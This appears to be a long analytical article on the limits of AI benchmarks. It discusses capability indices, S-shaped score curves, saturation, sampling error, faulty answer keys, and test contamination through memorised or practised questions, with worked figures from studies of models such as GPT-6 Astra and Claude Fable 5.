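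Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for why AI models' abilities improve together. The "deep" explanation is that models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them at once because customers want them all. Shared training text could also contribute, since most developers train on much the same internet.

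Benchmark scores look almost the same under either explanation, but the implications for a trend differ. If the deep explanation is right, a rise in the index is evidence of improvement on untested tasks too. If the contingent explanation is right, the index shows progress only on the kinds of task that developers have worked on, and its rise could slow if they spent less. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent explanation because of the Claude dimension and because developers spend heavily on specialised training data. However, it describes the Claude dimension as weak evidence, and the spending would also make sense if specialised training improved models generally. A better test would be whether the index predicts models' scores on an unusual task that was absent from their training, but outsiders rarely know what that training included.

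### Four abilities and a comparison with people

The case for several dimensions of ability is much stronger when the comparison includes people as well as models. Most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy but score close to chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Many models do well on GPQA but struggle with ARC-AGI, so no single ability can rank both people and models correctly on both tests.

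An extension of the ECI from late August 2026 deals with this by giving each test-taker four abilities. The expected score on a benchmark is

c + (1 − c) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where θ₁ to θ₄ are the abilities, a₁ to a₄ show how much the benchmark depends on each of them, and d is its difficulty. S is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and c is the score from guessing. The test-takers include nine groups of people, ranging from average members of the public to committees of experts.

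| Ability | Benchmarks that define it | Leading models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1 and 2, visual physics puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, chemistry and biology tests, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks in software and remote work | About level with skilled generalists |
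| Older question-answering | Early language benchmarks | Unclear, because nobody had run them on the leading models |

When AI overtakes people therefore depends on the ability, and it is hard to judge even for science. On the hardest part of GPQA, experts score 81% and the best model 95%, but broad recall helps on those questions, and few individual scientists have it. Doing science also requires many skills that a multiple-choice test doesn't measure.

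The four-ability version predicted missing scores far better than the one-ability version. Much of that improvement presumably comes from including people, so it doesn't prove that describing models alone requires four abilities.

The data are also too sparse to identify the four abilities without added assumptions. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score. Repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities until the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models still had lower fluid intelligence than average people.

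The second assumption complicates measuring progress. It influences the estimates only weakly, and the data can override it, but estimates for models with few scores will tend to follow a rising line because the analysts expected one. Part of the measured trend therefore comes from that expectation rather than from the scores.

### Easy questions that strong models get wrong

A model with a high average score can still fail in ways that would be startling in a person. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so researchers can check whether a model that answers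 one version can also answer the others.

Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and all the variants, with individual results from 80.5% to 92.4%. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the test. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

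Part of the drop from about 97% to 86% would occur even if errors were scattered at random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The stricter score is still the relevant one for anyone who wants a model to work unsupervised, because a single mistake can spoil a long task.

The error rates do not represent easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from early 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries. They also took their first ideas from failures shared on social media, and looked for questions on which a wrong answer would seem absurd. The share of visual errors therefore depends on this selection as well as on the models. But *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on its 2,876 visual questions, and its check that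 people could solve them did not depend on how models performed. Poor perception is therefore unlikely to be just a product of how Kelly and colleagues chose their questions.

An average hides a weak ability because a strong one can make up for it, whereas many jobs need both. Suppose a model reads charts correctly 60% of the time and draws the right conclusion from a correct reading 98% of the time. Its average is 79%, but it completes the job only about 59% of the time. Perfect reasoning would raise that to just 60%, while perfect chart reading would raise it to 98%.

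A model's ECI and its usefulness can therefore improve at different times. The index may climb for a year while one weakness still prevents models from doing a certain job. A later gain that barely moves the index may then make the job feasible. Epoch AI also notes that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI even though it is very capable in its own field.

### What rising IQ scores did and did not measure

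The meaning of an average can also change over time. Psychologists met this problem when they tried to explain why IQ scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. *Comparability of IQ scores over time* (2009) reports that scores in Estonia rose by 0.79 standard deviations, or about 12 IQ points, over 72 years. If the scores meant the same thing throughout that period, many ordinary students of the 1930s would count as distinctly slow by today's standard.

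Before accepting that, researchers check for measurement invariance, the condition that a test measures the same thing in the same way in different groups or years. Two people with the same ability should have the same expected score even if one took the test in 1935 and the other in 2005. For a part of an IQ test, a common way to write this is

expected score = τ + λ × ability

where τ is the starting level and λ is the number of points gained for each unit of ability. Measurement invariance requires both numbers to stay the same from one generation to the next.

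Researchers can test whether a change in general ability explains a change in scores. Suppose λ is 4 for a set of puzzles and 3 for a vocabulary test, so that a one-unit rise in general ability should raise puzzle scores by 4 points and vocabulary scores by 3. If puzzle scores rise by 8 points and vocabulary scores stay the same, no change in general ability can explain both results. Something specific to the puzzles must have changed, perhaps because schools now teach similar material or because people have become more willing to guess.

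Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, applied this kind of test to five data sets. Three were Dutch: an adult intelligence test from 1967 and 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 and 1995, and a children's test from 1982 and 1993. The other two came from earlier studies by other researchers. Wicherts and colleagues concluded that measurement invariance between generations was "untenable". In some parts of the tests, but not all, people from different generations with the same ability had different expected scores.

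So part of the rise in scores was not a rise in the common factor. Wicherts and colleagues did not show that general ability had stayed the same, and old and new scores can still be useful when invariance fails. In *An item-level examination of the Flynn effect on the National Intelligence Test*, Must (2013) compared Estonian students from 1934 and 2006 question by question. Shiu analysed the same two groups and found that more than half of the questions in each part of the test worked the same way in both years. Those questions can link the old scale to the new one.

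AI benchmarks could fail in the same way. A model that has practised on millions of ARC-style puzzles may score higher than an older model with the same general ability, which amounts to a higher τ on that one test. Krakauer partly checked for this by tracking the weights of four benchmarks in the common factor as newer models were added to the data, and the weights hardly changed. But this is evidence only about λ, because practice can raise a benchmark's scores without changing its weight.

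Zhu's price index, built from benchmark scores, suggests how much it may matter if benchmark questions or answers were in the models' training data. Leaving out the benchmarks suspected of such contamination barely changed the ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but it changed the index's yearly movement by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.6 each year.

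## Why a single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress

A benchmark can misrepresent the pace of progress even if it tests the same ability every year with questions that no model has seen. Scores cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so the trend in scores must flatten near both limits, even when ability improves steadily.

### How steady progress turns into an S-shaped curve

Statisticians often describe the bend with a logistic curve:

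score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Ability and difficulty are positions on the same scale, and e is a constant of about 2.718. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also defines difficulty as the midpoint of the curve.

Suppose the best model's ability rises by exactly one unit a year, starting three units below the benchmark's difficulty.

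| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 7 |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 7 |

Ability rose at the same rate throughout, but someone who saw only the first four scores would conclude that progress was speeding up, and someone who saw only the last four would conclude that it was slowing down.

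A designer can make a benchmark cover a wider range of ability by mixing easy and hard questions. This lowers its discrimination, meaning that the score rises less sharply with ability. At any given time, most of the questions will be too easy or too hard to separate the best models. Adding more questions helps, but good ones are expensive to write.

### Floors and ceilings

Near either end of the curve, a small difference in score can represent a large difference in ability. Going from 50% to 51% takes 0.04 units of ability, while going from 95% to 96% takes 0.23 and going from 98% to 99% takes 0.70. The curve is symmetric, so the same is true near zero.

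A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that weak and fairly strong models all score close to zero. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a recent case, a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems associated with Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300, and must produce a proof that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

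The four models that scored zero may differ in mathematical ability, just as two letters may differ in weight even though a bathroom scale reads zero for both. A model that could solve 4% of such problems would have about a 6% chance of solving none of the 68, so even Astra's lead is uncertain.

Floor effects are easy to misread as a lack of ability. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the best models solved less than 2% of them. This showed only that the problems were too hard for those models, but Scientific American concluded that the models "lacked the ability to reason". The same article acknowledges that such models could answer many complicated mathematical questions.

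### Sampling error

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of those its designers could have asked, so every score depends partly on luck. If a model answers a share s of n questions correctly, the usual estimate of this uncertainty is

standard error = √(s × (1 − s) / n)

GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, has 198 questions. If one model scores 93% and another scores 95%, they have answered 184 and 188 questions correctly. The standard errors of these scores are 1.8 and 1.5 points, so the standard error of the difference is 2.4 points. The gap would have to exceed 4.7 points to establish, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the second model was better. Confirming a gap of 2 points would take about 1,100 questions.

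Comparing the models question by question can be more precise, because both answer the same questions. Even then, four extra correct answers are not enough to show that one model is better. In the clearest case, the second model correctly answers every question the first does, plus four more. If the two were equally good, four questions on which they differed would all favour the same model one time in eight, as often as four coin tosses all land the same way.

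In September 2026, OpenAI published GPQA Diamond scores for six models, ranging from 92.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra. That gap is within the margin of error. Five of the six also had scores on Terminal-Bench Science, a newer benchmark, ranging from 21% to 65%. The models probably differ in how well they do scientific work, but GPQA Diamond can no longer detect the difference.

A benchmark measures ability less precisely as scores approach 100%. The standard error of the score shrinks, but each percentage point represents a larger difference in ability, which more than offsets the smaller error. With 198 equally difficult questions, the standard error of ability is 0.14 units at a score of 50%, 0.33 at 95% and 0.71 at 99%.

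### Wrong answer keys

Adding questions to a benchmark reduces sampling error but does not correct wrong official answers. FrontierMath's problems range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level in Tiers 1 to 3 and are research-level in Tier 4. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked these original problems, but in May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them.

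After people checked the flagged problems, the share of problems with errors was higher, at 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Every model's score went up, but the rankings stayed similar, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can distort the trend while leaving the ranking of models nearly intact. If a test marks correct answers as wrong on 42% of its problems, a perfect model scores 58%, and progress seems to stop as models approach that score. A model that would score 20% with a correct key gets 12%, and one that would score 80% gets 46%, so a gain of 60 points shrinks to 34.

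### How many benchmarks have stopped separating the best models

A saturated benchmark no longer separates the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks, recording 14 properties of each, such as its age, its size and who wrote the questions. The paper calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that seems achievable. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that level, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

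Their index takes the gap between the first and fifth best scores and divides it by the standard error of that gap. If the result is R, then

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 if the top five models have the same score and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. It was at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92.

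The count of 29 is less reliable than it looks. The index measures only how close the scores are, so the count includes benchmarks that have merely stagnated. LiveBench, for example, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. The researchers also calculate standard errors from the square root of the number of questions, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. This treats MATH-500's 500 questions as if there were only about 22. Using all 500 would give it an index of 0.14, which counts as low, although the one-point gap in scores would still not be statistically significant.

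When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions for every benchmark, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 55% of those more than five years old and 43% of those less than two years old. That difference could be due to chance, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation in an analysis of all the properties together. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because more questions make small differences detectable.

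Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age. One example was ARC-AGI, which the researchers still classed as unsaturated. By September 2026, the leading models in OpenAI's table scored at least 97.5% on its first version and at least 89% on its second, so expert writing seems to delay saturation but not prevent it.

Keeping the test questions secret had no detectable effect on saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. Secrecy mainly stops models from memorising answers, so it doesn't prevent saturation caused by real improvement. Whether models chose from a list of answers or wrote their own didn't matter either. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

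### FrontierMath from 2% to 94%

FrontierMath went from one end of the curve to the other in less than two years.

| Date | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Under 2% | |
| Start of 2025, after o3 | 24% | |
| October 2025 | | 13% |
| End of 2025 | 41% | |
| Early 2026 | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026, corrected version | 87% | 88% |
| September 2026, corrected version | 94% | 98% |

The first figure is from Epoch AI's launch announcement, and those for the start and end of 2025 are from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The median forecast in that survey for the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. The 94% figure is from Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

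Between the end of 2025 and June 2026, the best score on Tiers 1–3 rose 46 points from 41%, but some of that rise came from the corrected answers. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem before the corrections, the 41% would correspond to about 70% on the sound problems, and the real rise would be about 17 points.

That adjustment is probably too large. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists an October 2025 article reporting that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. If models never got credit for faulty problems, they would already have solved nearly every sound one by then. More likely, they still got credit for some faulty ones. The true rise was therefore probably between 17 and 46 points, a range too wide to show whether progress was faster in those six months than in the year before.

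The early figures have a similar problem. OpenAI's own test results for o3 differ from Epoch AI's, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons. OpenAI may have given its models more computing power or better supporting software, or used an early set of 180 problems instead of the later 290.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of the problems, so its models might have had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* checked for this by comparing GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI does not have. The model solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second on Tiers 1–3, but 25% and 55% on Tier 4. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the groups are too small to rule out an advantage.

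Tier 4 is now too small and too easy to rank the leading models. The corrected version has 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% means 40 correct answers, and Claude Fable 5's 87.8% means 36. A difference of four questions is not enough to show that one model is better.

### Writing a harder test

When a benchmark saturates, designers usually write a harder one. This separates the best models again, but it starts a new series of scores, as each version of ARC-AGI did. They have to do this often. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an Epoch AI podcast with two of the organisation's benchmark builders, the host estimates that most benchmarks last only months. GPQA lasted unusually long, at about two years.

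Like ARC-AGI's designers, others look for tasks that current models fail. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, recommends trying a few of the harder tasks early and moving to another project if models can already solve them. Scientific American described mathematicians trying to write questions that o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, could not answer. If designers always set the difficulty three units above the best model, that model will score 5% on every new benchmark, whether ability has risen by one unit or by ten since the last one.

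Choosing questions because a model failed them can make the model appear to improve when it hasn't changed. A model with an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly will get about 200 wrong on its first try. If a designer makes a benchmark of those 200 and runs the same model again, it will score about 80%, although its recorded score on those questions was zero. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the effect is usually smaller, but it always makes the second result look like an improvement.

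A benchmark made of unsolved problems excludes any that AI has already solved. For one such benchmark, the mathematician Thomas Bloom picked 68 Erdős problems from those still open in August 2026. He estimates that AI had already solved three to five others of similar importance, which were therefore left out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. This count is not comparable with the models' official scores, because the outside attempts did not follow the benchmark's rules or budget.

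Future models may see those 17 solutions in training. To keep the comparison fair, Epoch AI excludes problems solved before a model's training data ends and compares all models on the rest. But the remaining problems will tend to be the ones AI has failed to solve for longest, so the benchmark will get harder as models improve, and scores could stay flat even when progress is steady.

Burnham argues that a benchmark is useful even if models have saturated it by its release date, because it replaces a vague impression of their abilities with a number. This is a good argument about measuring the level of ability, but a trend requires at least two readings on the same scale, and such a benchmark provides only a lower limit for the first.

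### Tasks without a top score

In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Burnham argues that traditional reasoning tests are obsolete. These tests use written questions that are easy to mark and that human experts can answer in a few hours. Burnham proposes giving up at least one of these features.

One way to leave a benchmark more room for progress is to add pictures. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The best models got about 40% right. Another way is to set longer tasks, such as writing a compiler as good as the ones programmers use. A third is to set work that needs human judges. Officials of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, marked AI solutions by the same rules as human contestants' solutions. Even with these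 changes, models can still reach the top. On one test of handling very long texts, Claude Mythos alone raised the best score from below 40% to 80%.

The final option is to test beyond what human experts can do, including with tasks that have no maximum score. AlgoTune measures how much AI systems can speed up numerical programs. ALE-Bench measures how well they can write programs that search for good solutions to difficult planning problems, and PostTrainBench tests how well they can improve other AI models through further training. A human result may be used for comparison, but a system that beats it can still improve its score.

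MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, still scores answers as right or wrong, but its designers can make the tasks much harder. A model has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the code. The programs could in principle range from a few dozen lines to tens of millions, so one kind of task could cover a long stretch of progress. Even so, models could do many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. By May 2026 they could rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines, which Tom Adamczewski, the benchmark's lead engineer, guesses would take a person several weeks. A program with ten times as many lines is also not necessarily ten times as hard to rebuild, and the same increase in length may add more difficulty at some sizes than at others.

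A benchmark with no top score still has the problem of units. If successive models cut a program's running time from 100 seconds to 50, then 25, then 12.5, progress is slowing down when measured in seconds saved but speeding up when measured as a multiple of the original speed. Eventually the program will run about as fast as the hardware allows, and better models will then get nearly the same result, even though the scale has no official maximum.

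## Whether scores from different years can be compared

Scores from different years may not be comparable even when the questions stay the same and the scores are well clear of 0% and 100%. A newer model may have been trained on the test questions, trained more on similar ones, or tested with more computing power and better software. Each of these advantages can raise its score without an equal gain in reasoning. They distort a trend mainly when their effect changes over time. An advantage that adds five points to every model's score does not change the yearly gains, but one that grows by five points a year adds five points to each year's apparent gain in reasoning.

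### Test questions in the training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four sources of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Text that developers collect from the web may include a benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through its questions. The sample questions and answers used in later training may resemble those in the test. Some developers also add test questions deliberately to raise their scores.

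Developers often filter out training text that shares long runs of words with a test, but this misses paraphrases. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by wording and by meaning. But the check covered only the team's own tasks, and the web text used in a model's earlier training may already have included the test questions.

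Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so they look for signs in its behaviour that it has memorised test questions. One method hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on established benchmarks. They still guessed some of the hidden options in the new questions, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a correct guess does not prove memorisation. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable detection method, so a test that finds no contamination rarely rules it out.

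The clearest evidence comes from models that write out test questions that were not in their prompts. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet trained to be assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash wrote out the next four problems in order, with the official solutions. It also reproduced a typo, "examble".

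The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every item it had reproduced as wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems reproduced | Average score | Average after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 74% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The correction moves ERNIE from first to last of the four models, but it is harsh because it treats every question ERNIE had seen as one it would otherwise have failed. On the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, ERNIE reproduced 80% of the questions, and its score falls from 91% to 17%. From those figures, it solved about 86% of the questions it did not reproduce, compared with 92% of those it did. Either it had also seen the questions it did not reproduce word for word, or it could have solved most of the test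 anyway. The result therefore proves that ERNIE had seen the tests, but does not prove that it is the weakest model.

Contamination can matter most for the last few points on a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public software projects, and hidden tests check each fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. Faults in the tests or the description made 59.4% of them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. These problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no prior knowledge of them could hardly score above 84%. The best score had risen six points in six months, to 80.9%.

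Models can pass faulty problems if they have memorized something the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI also had GPT-5 prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

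### Rewritten and newly written questions

To estimate how many points contamination adds, researchers compare scores on a benchmark with scores on new questions of the same difficulty. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. Two language models trained before GSM8K existed also scored about the same on both sets.

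Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Either they could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them, or their developers had kept the test out of training more carefully. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have kept the test out of training for that model alone. Models whose scores dropped could still solve problems they had not seen. Microsoft's small Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

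In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) changed the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K questions to make 50 variants of each. If a model reasons its way to an answer, these changes should make little difference. But 21 of 25 models scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the variants. The gap was clear for small models such as Google's Gemma2-9B and negligible for GPT-4o.

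Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. They based this partly on another experiment, in which adding one irrelevant remark to a question lowered scores by up to 65%. The drop shows that models were easily distracted in 2024, but it is weak evidence of contamination, because the remark also made the questions harder.

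Both studies are fairly reassuring about a trend line through the best GSM8K scores up to 2024, because contamination had raised weaker models' scores much more than the leaders'. Even in May 2026, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 Pro regularly got one GSM8K question wrong, which would be odd if it had memorised the answers.

Newer evidence is more worrying. *Benchleaking* tested two recent models on 89 programming tasks and on versions of those tasks with changed requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changed tasks may be harder, which could explain some of the drop. Both models also fell by similar amounts, so Kimi's lead shrank only from 8 points to 5.5, and with 89 tasks that change could easily be due to chance.

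Contamination distorts a trend more when it differs between a model and its successor. On 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, another programming benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. The earlier Kimi K3 did so on one. For a task about writing choral music, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked. Guessing does not easily explain the rise from 1 to 9, though a model might guess some of these rules, because choirs have conventional ranges. Part of any improvement between the two models on this benchmark could therefore come from memory.

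*Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) found a similar pattern on a test of American tax law, with newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4 showing more contamination than earlier ones. On questions about whether a legal conclusion follows, Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% with about 90% contamination, while GPT-4.1 scored 86% with about 30%. Newer models are also more capable, so it is unclear how much of the nine-point gap came from contamination. But the advantage from contamination may be growing, which would make the trend in scores misleading.

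### Practice without a leak

A model can also score higher after practicing a type of question, even if it never saw the test. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three GSM8K-style problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to work out a new problem step by step, while the second can follow a familiar pattern. Developers can also provide this practice indirectly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trains a model only on the highest-scoring tenth of the text.

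Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured what such practice contributes to apparent progress. They took 56 base models and divided them at November 2023, around the time when developers began to describe adding questions and answers to early training. To compare old and new models fairly, they allowed for the computing power that went into training each one:

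score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computing power, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and α is how much scores rise with more computing power beyond that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. This lead was 7 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and 19 points on GSM8K.

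The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. None of this came from the tests. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero.

Two further experiments support the explanation. When the researchers gave the extra training to only some of the older models, those models led the other older models by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. The second experiment changed the format of MMLU, which normally lists four options and asks for a letter. When the researchers instead checked which answer the model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question, the newer models' lead fell to less than a point. Memorised answers should have helped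 in either format, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice tests without gaining much knowledge.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues calculate that giving all models equal practice shrinks the apparent progress since November 2023 to about a sixth. This reduction applies only to progress at a given amount of training computation. Developers also trained larger models on more data, and the gains from doing so remain after the adjustment. Newer models were often much cheaper to run, too. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which was almost nine times its size and took similar computing power to train.

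These models predate reasoning models, but in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) applied the idea to small models already trained to reason about mathematics. They first trained each model further on one problem with a known answer. They then had it answer each test problem many times and rewarded answers that matched its most common one. This extra training nearly eliminated the average 27-point lead that the 7-billion-parameter mathematics models had held over their base model.

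Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task and not better reasoning. But the equal practice they gave the models also trains them to solve such problems, so it may have taught the base model to reason better. The result shows that the base model could reach the same level with little additional training, not that it already reasoned that well. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept a consistent lead after all the models had been given the same practice, so familiarity doesn't fully explain their advantage.

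Practice can therefore be a real gain in ability, as it is for people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were faster there, and the organisers let everyone do it. That training may not have made them faster at sea level, though. On MMLU, most of the newer models' advantage disappeared when the format changed, so that gain was narrow. Practice in arithmetic probably carries over to more of the problems people care about.

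### Why rankings survive better than scores

Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers behind the experiment on practice, argues that the most dependable result of a benchmark is its ranking of models. Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, uses the history of ImageNet, an image recognition test that dominated the 2010s. Researchers built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset of the same size, and trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, but accuracy figures did not carry over even between similar datasets.

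Hardt thinks this regularity is weaker for language models because some are better prepared for a given test than others. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, before and after giving every model the same training for each benchmark. Kendall's tau, their measure of agreement, is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The training raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks on average put about 76% of model pairs in the same order before the training and 88% after.

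Revising a benchmark can change the gaps between models' scores without changing their ranking. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives an example, with scores for six models on the old and new versions of the company's programming test.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
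| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

Five of the six models keep their order across the two versions, while SWE-2 falls from third place to last. But Opus 5.5's lead over Gemini 4 Argon grows from 7 points to 19. Someone choosing a model would make the same choice with either version, but the two give very different measures of progress.

Equal practice requires retraining every model, so it does not solve this problem for the leading models, which their developers keep private and outsiders cannot freely retrain. It also hides how well a model performs without further training, which matters to users because most of them use a model as it comes. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt accept that ordinary scores remain useful for judging this.

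### Attempts, budgets and software

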